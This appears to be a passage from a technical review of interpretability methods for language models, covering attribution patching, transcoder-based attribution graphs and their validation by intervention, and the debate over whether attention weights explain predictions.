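Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, turned the routes into an interactive picture and tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters. Green lines are attention edges, purple squares are MLPs and circles are states of the residual stream. The user can raise or lower the threshold to see fewer or more lines. Clicking on a green line shows which head was most responsible for it, with the head's attention map beside a map of its contributions. The attention weights for each position always sum to 1, however little the head matters, while the contributions sum to the head's importance at that step. A head with a striking attention map can therefore have an almost empty contribution map.

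### Estimating a patch from its slope

An information flow route shows how much of a vector arrived along an edge. Patching measures how the model's answer changes when the edge carries something else, which is closer to what people mean by a cause. But it needs a separate forward pass for every edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. There are so many because every component can receive the output of every earlier one, and each attention head has separate query, key and value inputs.

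Attribution patching estimates the result of each patch from a slope:

- estimated change = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) · slope of the output with respect to the activation

Attribution patching is gradient times input with a second prompt as the baseline. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients, so each estimate then takes only a multiplication. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda compares this with ordinary patching on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching needs about as much compute as four, a 30,000-fold reduction.

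In the two-token head, replacing B's content, worth 4, with content worth 3 gives an estimate of 0.1 × (3 − 4) = −0.10, which is correct. With min(x, 1), the estimate is wrong whichever prompt the researcher starts from. If x is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the other, the slope at 2 is 0, so the estimate is no change, but the real patch would lower the output by 1. If the researcher instead patches x from 0 to 2, the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is a rise of 2, twice the true rise.

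Nanda therefore presents the technique as a way to generate hypotheses and recommends checking the highest-scoring candidates with real patches. He reports that it works fairly well for small activations, such as one head's output, and badly for large ones, such as a whole residual stream.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs in a key detail, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". The loss is a number that rises as the model loses the behaviour under study, here its preference for "are" over "is". For an edge from component u to component v:

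- EAP score = (u's output on the corrupted prompt − u's output on the clean prompt) · slope of the loss with respect to v's input

A score of 0.4 is a prediction that the loss would rise by about 0.4 if v alone received u's output from the corrupted prompt and the rest of the model responded as usual. The nodes of an EAP graph are heads and MLPs instead of words, so you can't lay the graph over a sentence as you can an attention map.

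Syed and colleagues ranked the edges by the size of their scores and compared the top ones with circuits that researchers had found by hand. EAP recovered those circuits better than ACDC did when averaged over three tasks, although on one task its scores matched the effects of real patches only loosely.

Flat slopes can make EAP miss edges entirely. In the worst case, a researcher measures each patch's effect with KL divergence, which is how far the patch moves the model's predictions from the original ones. Before any patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so every slope is zero and EAP scores every edge 0.

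Hanna and colleagues borrowed the remedy from integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, keeps the difference in u's output but averages the slope over several inputs that blend the corrupted prompt into the clean one:

- EAP-IG score = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · average slope of the loss with respect to v's input, over m blended inputs

They found that m = 5 steps were enough. The score is still an estimate with any number of steps, because the blending changes the whole input at once, whereas a real patch changes one edge.

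To compare EAP with EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues kept only the best-scoring edges in GPT-2 Small, fed corrupted values through all the others, and checked whether the model still behaved as before. On six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits did at least as well as EAP's. The difference was large for verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low, and the circuit couldn't work without it. This kind of test has critics, but missing an essential edge is a clear failure.

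Both methods produce the same kind of graph as full patching at a small fraction of the cost:

| Method | What an edge's score means | Cost of scoring every edge in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | How close the edge's vector is to the sum it joins | 1 forward pass |
| Patching every edge | The measured change in the output when that edge alone carries its value from the other prompt | About 32,500 forward passes |
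| EAP | An estimate of that change from the slope at the clean prompt | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| EAP-IG | An estimate of that change from the average slope between the prompts | Up to about 5 times as much as EAP |

Relevance propagation is another way to handle flat or noisy slopes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference in activations but replaces the slope with a coefficient from relevance propagation. This takes the same three passes as attribution patching, and in the paper's tests the scores followed the effects of real patches more closely than attribution patching's did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses RelP in place of integrated gradients.

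These estimates are now routine tools. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that attribution was among the best approaches for locating circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes EAP and EAP-IG among its stable algorithms, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) chose EAP-IG for a large-scale analysis because it can score all components at once. However, *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) still lists flat slopes as a known failure of EAP.

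### Explaining mistakes on realistic benchmarks

Most of this work uses short, carefully matched sentences. But Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried attribution on mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks. The benchmarks covered instruction following, mathematics, coding and long AI-agent tasks with prompts that averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

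For each mistake, they identified the first wrong token and a better alternative, then scored each word by its contribution to the difference between the two logits. A positive score means the word pushed the model towards the mistake, and a negative score means it pushed towards the alternative. This contrast removes whatever supports both tokens equally, and it needs no corrupted prompt.

The researchers used AttnLRP to score the input words, then built a graph whose nodes are the hidden states at each token position and layer. Each edge shows how much relevance an upper state passes to a lower one. They calculated this by treating the upper state's relevance as the output and applying gradient times input to the lower state. This would normally take a backward pass for every upper state, so they processed several at once. In a timing test with 1,508 tokens, processing eight together cut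 the time from 6.2 seconds to 2.7.

Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures but analysed only about a fifth of them. They kept only failures where swapping in the alternative token put the answer back on a correct course and where the model had preferred the wrong token by more than 1 logit. This makes the comparisons clean, but we can learn little from the results about errors that build up over many steps.

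One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and banned commas. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. By the scores, the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against this choice. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the same word had a clearly negative score. Giving too little weight to a relevant word was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

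Word scores explained less in another case. The model had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names for a tonic, putting the names in double angle brackets. It repeated the request correctly, but then wrote "First" when it should have opened the brackets. "First" was the next word of the prompt, so the model had probably kept copying. The words that favoured brackets had strong negative scores, but "First" still won by 5.25 logits.

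The graph showed the balance shifting at layer 16, where the relevance in favour of the brackets jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First". The position of "First" then sent large amounts of relevance to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, and "First" ended ahead. This account is detailed and testable, because a researcher could patch those three connections and see whether the model opened the brackets.

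Tan and colleagues tested the word scores by intervention. Masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring words was enough to turn the model away from its mistake. This supports the word scores more than the graph's edges. The researchers also judged by eye whether a heatmap or graph explained a failure. Two of them checked each finding, but people who already know that a prompt bans commas will find a faint score on "commas" a plausible explanation.

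They also ran larger models on the instruction-following failures. The scores became more negative as the models grew and corrected the mistakes, and they take this as evidence that scale brings genuine improvement. Part of the shift is expected, because the scores divide up a logit difference that itself became more negative. A more informative result is that the words of the instruction clearly counted against the mistake in the larger models, but not in the smallest one.

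The graph left many failures on the mathematics benchmark unexplained. In one, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175²⁰ after "1.4" and chose 0 instead of 1. Each node in the graph adds up the relevance of a whole hidden state, so it can't show how the model computed a digit. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors may require tracing individual neurons.

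## The case for graphs built from a more readable replacement model

Tracing individual neurons would give a finer graph than tracing whole hidden states, but many of its nodes would be unreadable. A neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Whole heads and MLPs are no easier to label, because each does many jobs, depending on the text.

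*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to get around this. They trained a second network to imitate the MLPs using features, learned units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or text inside an acronym. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. An attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another and the answer on one prompt.

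The graph describes the replacement model, so it may be wrong about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as "hypotheses about mechanisms, which must be validated with perturbation experiments". In these experiments, they change a feature's activation inside the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath defend this use of graphs in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post by five organisations from August 2025. They argue that the mechanisms inside a model are often too surprising to guess, so researchers need a way to look at the data before they have a theory. They compare this to the careful cataloguing of finch beaks that inspired the theory of evolution. Edge patching needs a pair of matched prompts and a behaviour the researcher has already chosen, whereas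 an attribution graph needs only one prompt once somebody has trained the features.

### Training a stand-in for the MLPs

The trained component that imitates an MLP is called a transcoder. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to solve a problem with sparse autoencoders, an older tool that finds readable features in the activations at one point in the model. To trace how such a feature affects a later one, a researcher still has to go through the MLPs in between, where the feature is a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features replace those neurons.

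Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The calculation has three steps:

- pre-activation of a feature = its encoder vector · the residual stream at its layer
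- activation = the pre-activation if it exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0
- imitated MLP output at a layer = the sum, over all features at that layer or below, of activation × decoder vector for that layer

Training adjusts the vectors to make two quantities small at once. One is the squared difference between the imitated and the true MLP outputs, added up over all layers. The other is a penalty for activity:

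- penalty = λ × Σ tanh(c × length of the feature's decoder vectors × its activation)

Tanh levels off at 1, so the sum roughly counts the active features. A larger λ leaves fewer of them active, and c controls how quickly the penalty levels off. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The one for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active.

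A cross-layer transcoder shortens the graph because its features can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same piece of information layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer shows every repetition as a new node. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", such a graph contained a path of length seven made of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1, and the average path from the input to the answer shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may skip steps that the original model actually performs.

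### Making the copy exact on one prompt

With the transcoder in place of the MLPs, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on only about half of a set of test prompts. Small errors add up from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the general one in three ways:

- At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the imitated one. This difference is a fixed vector, and the graph shows it as an error node.
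- They fix the attention weights at the values from the original model's run on the prompt.
- They also fix the normalisation denominators. A transformer divides each vector by a measure of its size before a component reads it, and the local model keeps using the numbers from the original run.

On this prompt, every activation and logit now equals the original model's. This doesn't show that the transcoder is good, because a worse one would also match, but with larger error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and can diverge farther away.

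The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. Everything between one feature's activation and the next feature's pre-activation is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. This gives a simple formula for the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t:

- edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ
- pre-activation of t = the sum of all edges into t

Here aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is how much t's pre-activation rises per unit of that activation. To compute the weight, a program traces s's output along every direct route to t, through the residual stream and attention heads, and takes the dot product of the result with t's encoder vector. Routes that pass through a third feature don't count towards this edge and appear instead as paths of several edges.

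Suppose feature s has an activation of 2 on the word "Digital", and each unit of activation writes the vector (3, 1). A head at the last position gives "Digital" an attention weight of 0.5 and copies the vector unchanged, so each unit contributes (1.5, 0.5) at that position. If t's encoder vector is (1, −1), the weight from s to t is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the edge is 2 × 1 = 2. If another feature adds 1.5 and an error node subtracts 0.5, t's pre-activation is 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.

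Removing what s sends to t lowers t's pre-activation by exactly 2, to 1. But if t's threshold is 1.2, t switches off and its activation falls by 3, to 0. So the edge predicts the change in pre-activation exactly, but not always the change in activation.

The calculation between the two features is linear, so gradient times input, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, and ablation would all give this edge a score of 2. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *circuit-tracer* that one backward pass from a target gives exact weights for all the edges into it, rather than estimates like those from EAP.

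This makes the edges well defined, but they depend on the particular transcoder and on what the researcher has frozen. A different transcoder would give different nodes and edges. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. And because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that position.

### How a model completes an acronym

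Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the 18-layer research model. They gave it the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the made-up acronym with "DAG". "DAG" is a single token for the model, so the graph has to explain one logit.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers pruned it before reading it. They also grouped features that play the same role. For example, three features active on "Digital" responded to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered here, so they combined the three into one box, which they call a supernode.

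The simplified graph has three main paths, one for each letter:

- Features for "Digital" excite features that promote a D in first place, labelled "say D_".
- Features for "Analytics" excite a feature that promotes an A after another letter, labelled "say _A".
- Features for "Group" excite features that promote a G at the end.

These letter features activate features for longer pieces of the acronym, such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of "DAG". Each of the three words also has a direct edge to the logit, representing what attention heads carry there without going through another feature. Features for being inside an acronym, and for an N at the start of an acronym, also raise the logit. "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph can't show.

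To test these paths, the researchers suppressed one supernode at a time in the original model. They reversed the sign of each feature's activation, so that a feature at 2 went to −2, and kept the attention weights fixed. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also affected "say DA_", as expected if both words feed into it.

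Suppressing the "say _A" or "say DA_" group in the same way had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit, although their labels might suggest a larger one. The researchers did see an effect when they multiplied the activation of "say _A" by −5 instead. They explain the difference from "say D_" partly by size, because "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six. Another reason is that "say _A" affects the logit only through "say DA_".

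Some of the agreement between graph and experiment was nearly guaranteed. With attention fixed, the direct link between two features is a fixed weight, so reversing the first feature must shift the second's pre-activation by twice the edge, provided that the intervention covers all the layers in between. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say the real test is whether the change has the right knock-on effects. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, but it may not weaken C.

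The weakening of each word's letter features is therefore only modest evidence, and the effects further along the paths are stronger evidence. The researchers also chose, for each supernode, the range of layers in which suppression reduced the logit most. The experiments support the general layout of the graph but can't confirm the strengths of its connections.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Tan and colleagues' graph couldn't explain the choice of a digit, and the next example is a problem of the same kind. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95.

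Addition is a good task for checking feature labels. There are only 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, so a researcher can plot exactly which of them activate a feature. From examples in ordinary text, Ameisen and colleagues had thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but the plots showed that it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

The graph shows one path for the last digit and two paths for the size of the sum, one rougher than the other. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 ("_6") and a number ending in 9 ("_9") excite a feature for that combination ("_6 + _9"), which excites features for sums ending in 5. Meanwhile, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to features for a sum of about 92, and a number near 92 that ends in 5 is probably 95.

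Ameisen and colleagues call the combination features a lookup table and show why the model needs something like one. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions, one from each number. If a feature for "the sum is 5" were active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its pre-activations for those two problems would both be above the threshold. Those pre-activations add up to the same total as the ones for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems use the same four contributions. At least one of the pre-activations for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must therefore also be above the threshold, so the feature would be active on a wrong sum. This means no feature can compute a general sum from the two numbers in one step.

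The researchers then reversed groups of features, as they had for the acronym. Suppressing "_6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size paths mostly intact. The model then output 98 instead of 95 with high confidence.

The idea that the model uses the remaining digit twice doesn't explain both results. It would explain the 8 as the last digit of 9 + 9 once the 6 was gone. But suppressing "_9" should then give the last digit of 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

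The wider pattern is more convincing than either answer. When the researchers suppressed the rough-size features of the two numbers, the later size features weakened but the last-digit path didn't change. So each path could change without the other, as the graph predicts. A model that worked out the sum in a single sequence of steps probably wouldn't show this.

But this account covers only one sum. In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". The graphs can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y. The post also cites evidence from other researchers that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show lookup features and no obvious helix, so they may miss a regularity that only becomes visible across many sums.

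### Open tools and replications

Outsiders can't run these experiments on Claude because its weights are private. In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library that computes and draws the same kind of graph for open models and lets the user change features and rerun the model. The announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Hanna and colleagues tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

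They also used it to repeat one of Anthropic's Claude experiments on Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter Google model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph contained Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggests that the model first identifies the state and then finds its capital.

To test this, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and switched on California features, found with a prompt about Oakland, at 10 times their original strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 percent to 9, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30 percent.

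This is stronger evidence than Brunello and colleagues' experiment on a Mistral model, where inserting an "8" produced an 8. Here the researchers inserted "California" and got "Sacramento", so the rest of the model must have supplied the step from state to capital. The size of the intervention weakens this evidence. Ameisen and colleagues often needed similarly exaggerated values, and they describe their choice of strengths as "somewhat ad-hoc". They suspect that intervening on a few features captures only part of the mechanism.

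People can make graphs without writing code on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Users had generated over 7,000 graphs by August 2025, according to the joint post. That month, Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that users could also intervene on features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) added graphs for a small Qwen3 model that give attention its own readable nodes.

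Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, on one H100, a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features would take about 210 hours to train for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and one with 5 million features would take about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open library for this training in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression cut the storage needed for activations from about 20 terabytes to 4.

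Other groups have released trained transcoders. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* is a collection of interpretability tools with more than 1 trillion trained parameters in total. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends its transcoders, which cover every layer, for attribution graphs. It suggests that users may want the narrower versions, because tracing can require a very large amount of computation in bigger models.

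One common measure of a transcoder is its replacement score, the share of influence on the answer that starts at the input words rather than at error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers within a fixed total. With 360 active features, this method scored 0.617, compared with 0.577 when each layer had a fixed number. The gain is modest, and a large part of the influence still comes from error nodes.

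Two papers from August 2026 also build on circuit-tracer. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* has language models label and group the features, which people usually do by hand. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses the graphs to study linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from a model's activations.

Replications have mostly found sensible graphs, with some gaps and unreadable nodes. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* re-examined a task that earlier researchers had studied in GPT-2 by other methods, in which the model must produce a number greater than another. Goodfire found relevant features in the transcoder, including an unexpected one for whether numbers are odd or even. But the mechanism differed in places from the earlier account, and Goodfire suggests that sparse replacement models may break a computation down differently.

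### From text to images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the method to Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text. The researchers trained a separate transcoder for each of its 34 layers. In one experiment, they showed the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". They then suppressed the visual features for Mars and switched on features taken from the graph for a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed from Mars to Earth.

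The paper presents its circuits as "genuine causal mechanisms", but all these experiments used a model in which transcoders had already replaced the MLPs. They show that the graph describes the replacement model well. By Ameisen and colleagues' standard, which requires perturbing the original model, the claim about Gemma 3 itself is still a hypothesis.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) comes closer to that standard with image generators. It mainly studies FLUX.1, which turns random noise into a picture in a few steps. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one feature at one step, so it covers a small part of how the picture is made. When Mazur and colleagues change a feature, they use a transcoder only for the MLP that contains it and leave the rest of the generator unchanged.

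One of their graphs concerned objects that the generator tends to colour red even when the prompt asks for another colour, such as a white stop sign. The graph for a "red" feature showed that features on the words "stop sign" pushed it up, while features for the requested colour pushed it down. The researchers suppressed the "red" feature together with three of the sources that pushed it up, and generated 240 pictures from eight prompts. Somebody who didn't know which method had produced each picture then judged the results:

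| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" plus three features that tend to be active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" plus three features from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The third row is a control that most case studies of attribution graphs lack. It shows how well a researcher could do by choosing features that are often active at the same time as "red", without looking at any edges. The graph's advantage over this control in getting the colour right, 5.4 percentage points, was not statistically significant. Using the graph did preserve more of the objects, so its edges seem to contain some information that co-activation doesn't, though less than the jump from 36 to 82 percent suggests.

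## Whether attention or attribution better predicts the effect of an intervention

In the image-generator experiment, researchers suppressed features chosen from a graph and features chosen by a simpler rule to see which worked better. Attention weights and attribution scores need the same kind of test. Cutting a connection drawn as a thick line should change the output more than cutting one drawn as a thin line.

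In the older networks that researchers tested in 2019, gradient-based scores predicted the effect of removals better than attention weights did. In transformers, plain gradients are not clearly better predictors than plain attention, and some of the best predictions have come from multiplying the two.

### The dispute over attention in 2019

Most of the models in this dispute used a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries information forward. The network produced a vector for each word, and a single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors. A classifier then made its prediction from the average. Each text therefore had one set of attention weights, which people could display as a heatmap over the words.

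Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if such a heatmap explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and a very different set of weights should lead to a different prediction.

To test the first condition, they removed each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. They compared the ranking of words by this effect with the ranking by attention weight. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, attention had a τ of 0.34, which means the rankings agreed on about two thirds of the pairs. On newsgroup posts about baseball, τ was 0.06, hardly better than chance, and on hospital records of patients with anaemia it was about 0.46.

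Gradient-based attribution predicted the effect of removing a word better than attention did. On the same texts and models, its τ with that effect was about 0.2 higher on average.

Much of the weakness in attention's correlation with the effects of removing words came from the recurrent network. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a component that processed each word separately, the correlation (τ) rose by about 0.375 on average. The recurrent network probably mixed information from other words into each word's vector, as Brunner and colleagues found in BERT, and a large weight on a mixed vector doesn't mean that the word itself matters.

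For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one film review, the heatmap highlighted "waste", and the model's score was 0.01, a near-certain prediction that the review was negative. With different weights that highlighted "was" instead, the score was still 0.01. When they shuffled the weights 100 times, the median change in the score was only 0.006. For many other texts, an automated search found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Hospital records that indicated diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them are enough to show the diagnosis.

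An accurate map can fail this second test. Suppose the two tokens in the earlier example had equally useful contents, each adding 4 to the answer's logit at full weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they would contribute 3.6 and 0.4, so the map would show the contributions in the right proportion. But swapping the weights would leave the total at 4. The test correctly rules out the claim that the model gave its answer only because it attended to A, but it doesn't show that the map is wrong about how much A contributed.

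### Removing what attention points to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights predict the importance of the vectors the attention layer reads, rather than the importance of the original words. They used classifiers that sorted questions by topic or predicted the star ratings of reviews. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the classifier again.

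In most documents, removing the item with the highest weight changed the output more than removing a random one. The exceptions were mainly near ties. This is decent evidence that attention carries some information about importance. But even when two items' weights differed by as much as 0.4, removing either item often had almost the same effect. In more than four out of five documents, removing the top item left the decision unchanged, although the main models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

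They then removed items from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. Three of their rankings match the columns of the earlier table for the two-token head:

| Ranking | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gradient with respect to the attention weight | 0.1 | 4 |
| Product of the two | 0.09 | 0.40 |

The gradient here is how much the output would rise per unit of extra attention. In the toy head, this is the effect a token's content would have if its attention weight were 1.

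Ranking by attention usually beat a random ranking, but it often needed many more removals than ranking by gradient or by the product of the two. For every model that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking won at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking, and the product often did slightly better than the gradient. In models without mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, and the product still often needed the fewest removals.

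The way Serrano and Smith removed items may explain some of the weak effects. In the example with equally useful contents, removing A and rescaling B's weight to 1 leaves the logit at 4, so A seems not to matter. Without rescaling, the logit would fall by 3.6. They rescaled because the average would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in the classifier's training, and this shrinkage could also have distorted the results.

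### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had treated each attention weight as if it were independent of the model. In a trained model, the attention layer computes the weights from the word vectors, which develop alongside the layer during training. Weights set by hand may therefore have values that no trained layer would produce. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this possibility.

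The other objection, as *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarises it, is that people offer attention as one possible explanation, so the existence of another doesn't disprove it. This is fair for heatmaps when the claim made for them is modest. It helps less with a picture meant to show the causes of an answer, because a viewer wants to know what would happen if those causes were absent.

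Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests for recurrent models:

- Train the model with equal weights on every word. If it does just as well, the task doesn't need attention, and experiments on that task can tell us little about whether attention explains anything.
- Train the model several times from different random starting points. This shows how much attention weights vary anyway, so that researchers can judge whether an alternative set is unusual.
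- Freeze the attention weights from a trained model and give them to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If they improve its predictions, they contain useful information about the words.
- Train a whole second model to make the same predictions with different attention weights, instead of altering the weights of one text at a time.

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the earlier work hadn't proved that attention is useless for explanation. That seems right, and it weakens the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from their alternative heatmaps. But this comparison tested whether the weights help another network. It doesn't change the finding that gradients predict the effect of removing a word better than attention does.

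### Predicting the direction of an effect

After the dispute, researchers tried to repair attention maps. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several repairs, including one that accounts for the length of the vectors that attention weights multiply. This adds some information about content, but a length is never negative, so the map still can't show which words count against an answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how much this matters. For each input, they took the token or image region with the largest score, ignoring its sign, and removed it:

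- change in confidence = confidence in the answer before the removal − confidence after it
- violation = the score and the change have opposite signs

If a method gives a word a positive score, removing the word should lower the model's confidence. If the confidence rises instead, the word was evidence against the answer and its score has the wrong sign. For example, in a restaurant review that mentioned both "good service" and "horrible garbage", raw attention gave both phrases positive scores, although they pushed the prediction in opposite directions.

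Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on nine datasets and averaged the results over three ways of removing a token. The table shows seven of the methods, with random scores for comparison. The last column gives the average fall in confidence after removing the highest-scoring tokens, from the top 5 percent up to the top half, so higher numbers are better in that column.

| Method | Violations, simpler attention models | Violations, transformers | Fall in confidence, transformers |
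|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% | 0.146 |
| Attention rollout | not applicable | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Gradient × input | 12.1% | 50.1% | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% | 0.120 |
| Attention × its gradient, last layer | 6.9% | 28.7% | 0.127 |
| Attention × its gradient, all layers | not applicable | 21.2% | 0.318 |

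In the simpler models, attribution predicts the effect of an intervention much better than attention does. In the two transformers, gradient × input gets the sign of the effect wrong about half the time, and removing the tokens it ranks highest lowers confidence less than removing the tokens raw attention ranks highest. Integrated gradients also do slightly worse than raw attention on that measure. Rollout is worse than last-layer attention at finding influential tokens, the opposite of what Abnar and Zuidema found on verb agreement.

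The products of attention and the gradient did best. On one set of questions about images, raw attention had a violation rate of 40 percent. Multiplying it by only the gradient's sign cut this to 27 percent, by only the gradient's size to 25 percent, and by both to 6 percent. The gradient's size therefore matters as well as its sign. In terms of the toy head, the gradient adds the effect of the content, which the attention weight lacks.

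Depth may explain why gradients did worse in transformers. When Liu and colleagues added nonlinear layers to the simpler models, violations increased for almost every method. Both transformers answer questions about images, so the figures may not carry over to a model that writes text. The test also ignores how much removing a token changes confidence. A tiny rise counts as much as a large one, so some violations may have been harmless.

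### Moving attention in language models

A more direct way to test a cause is to change it. Dangal and Shakya (July 2026) did this with GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two small Llama models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They suspected that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) help models carry information across a sentence. If so, giving these tokens more attention might help.

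They added a constant to the attention score of every function token, before the softmax, in every head and layer:

- new score = original score + δ for a function token, and the original score for any other token

With δ = 2, the average attention weight on a function token five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama. The paper reports these changes as increases of 16 to 24 percent, which are relative to the starting weights. In absolute terms, the weight rose by less than 0.3 percentage points in both models.

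The models' behaviour hardly improved. In GPT-2 and the smaller Llama, Dangal and Shakya found no reliable improvement at any distance. The larger Llama got worse, but they ran that experiment with only two random seeds. On their measure of degradation, OPT improved by up to 2.8 percentage points over short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points over longer ones, for a net effect of about zero.

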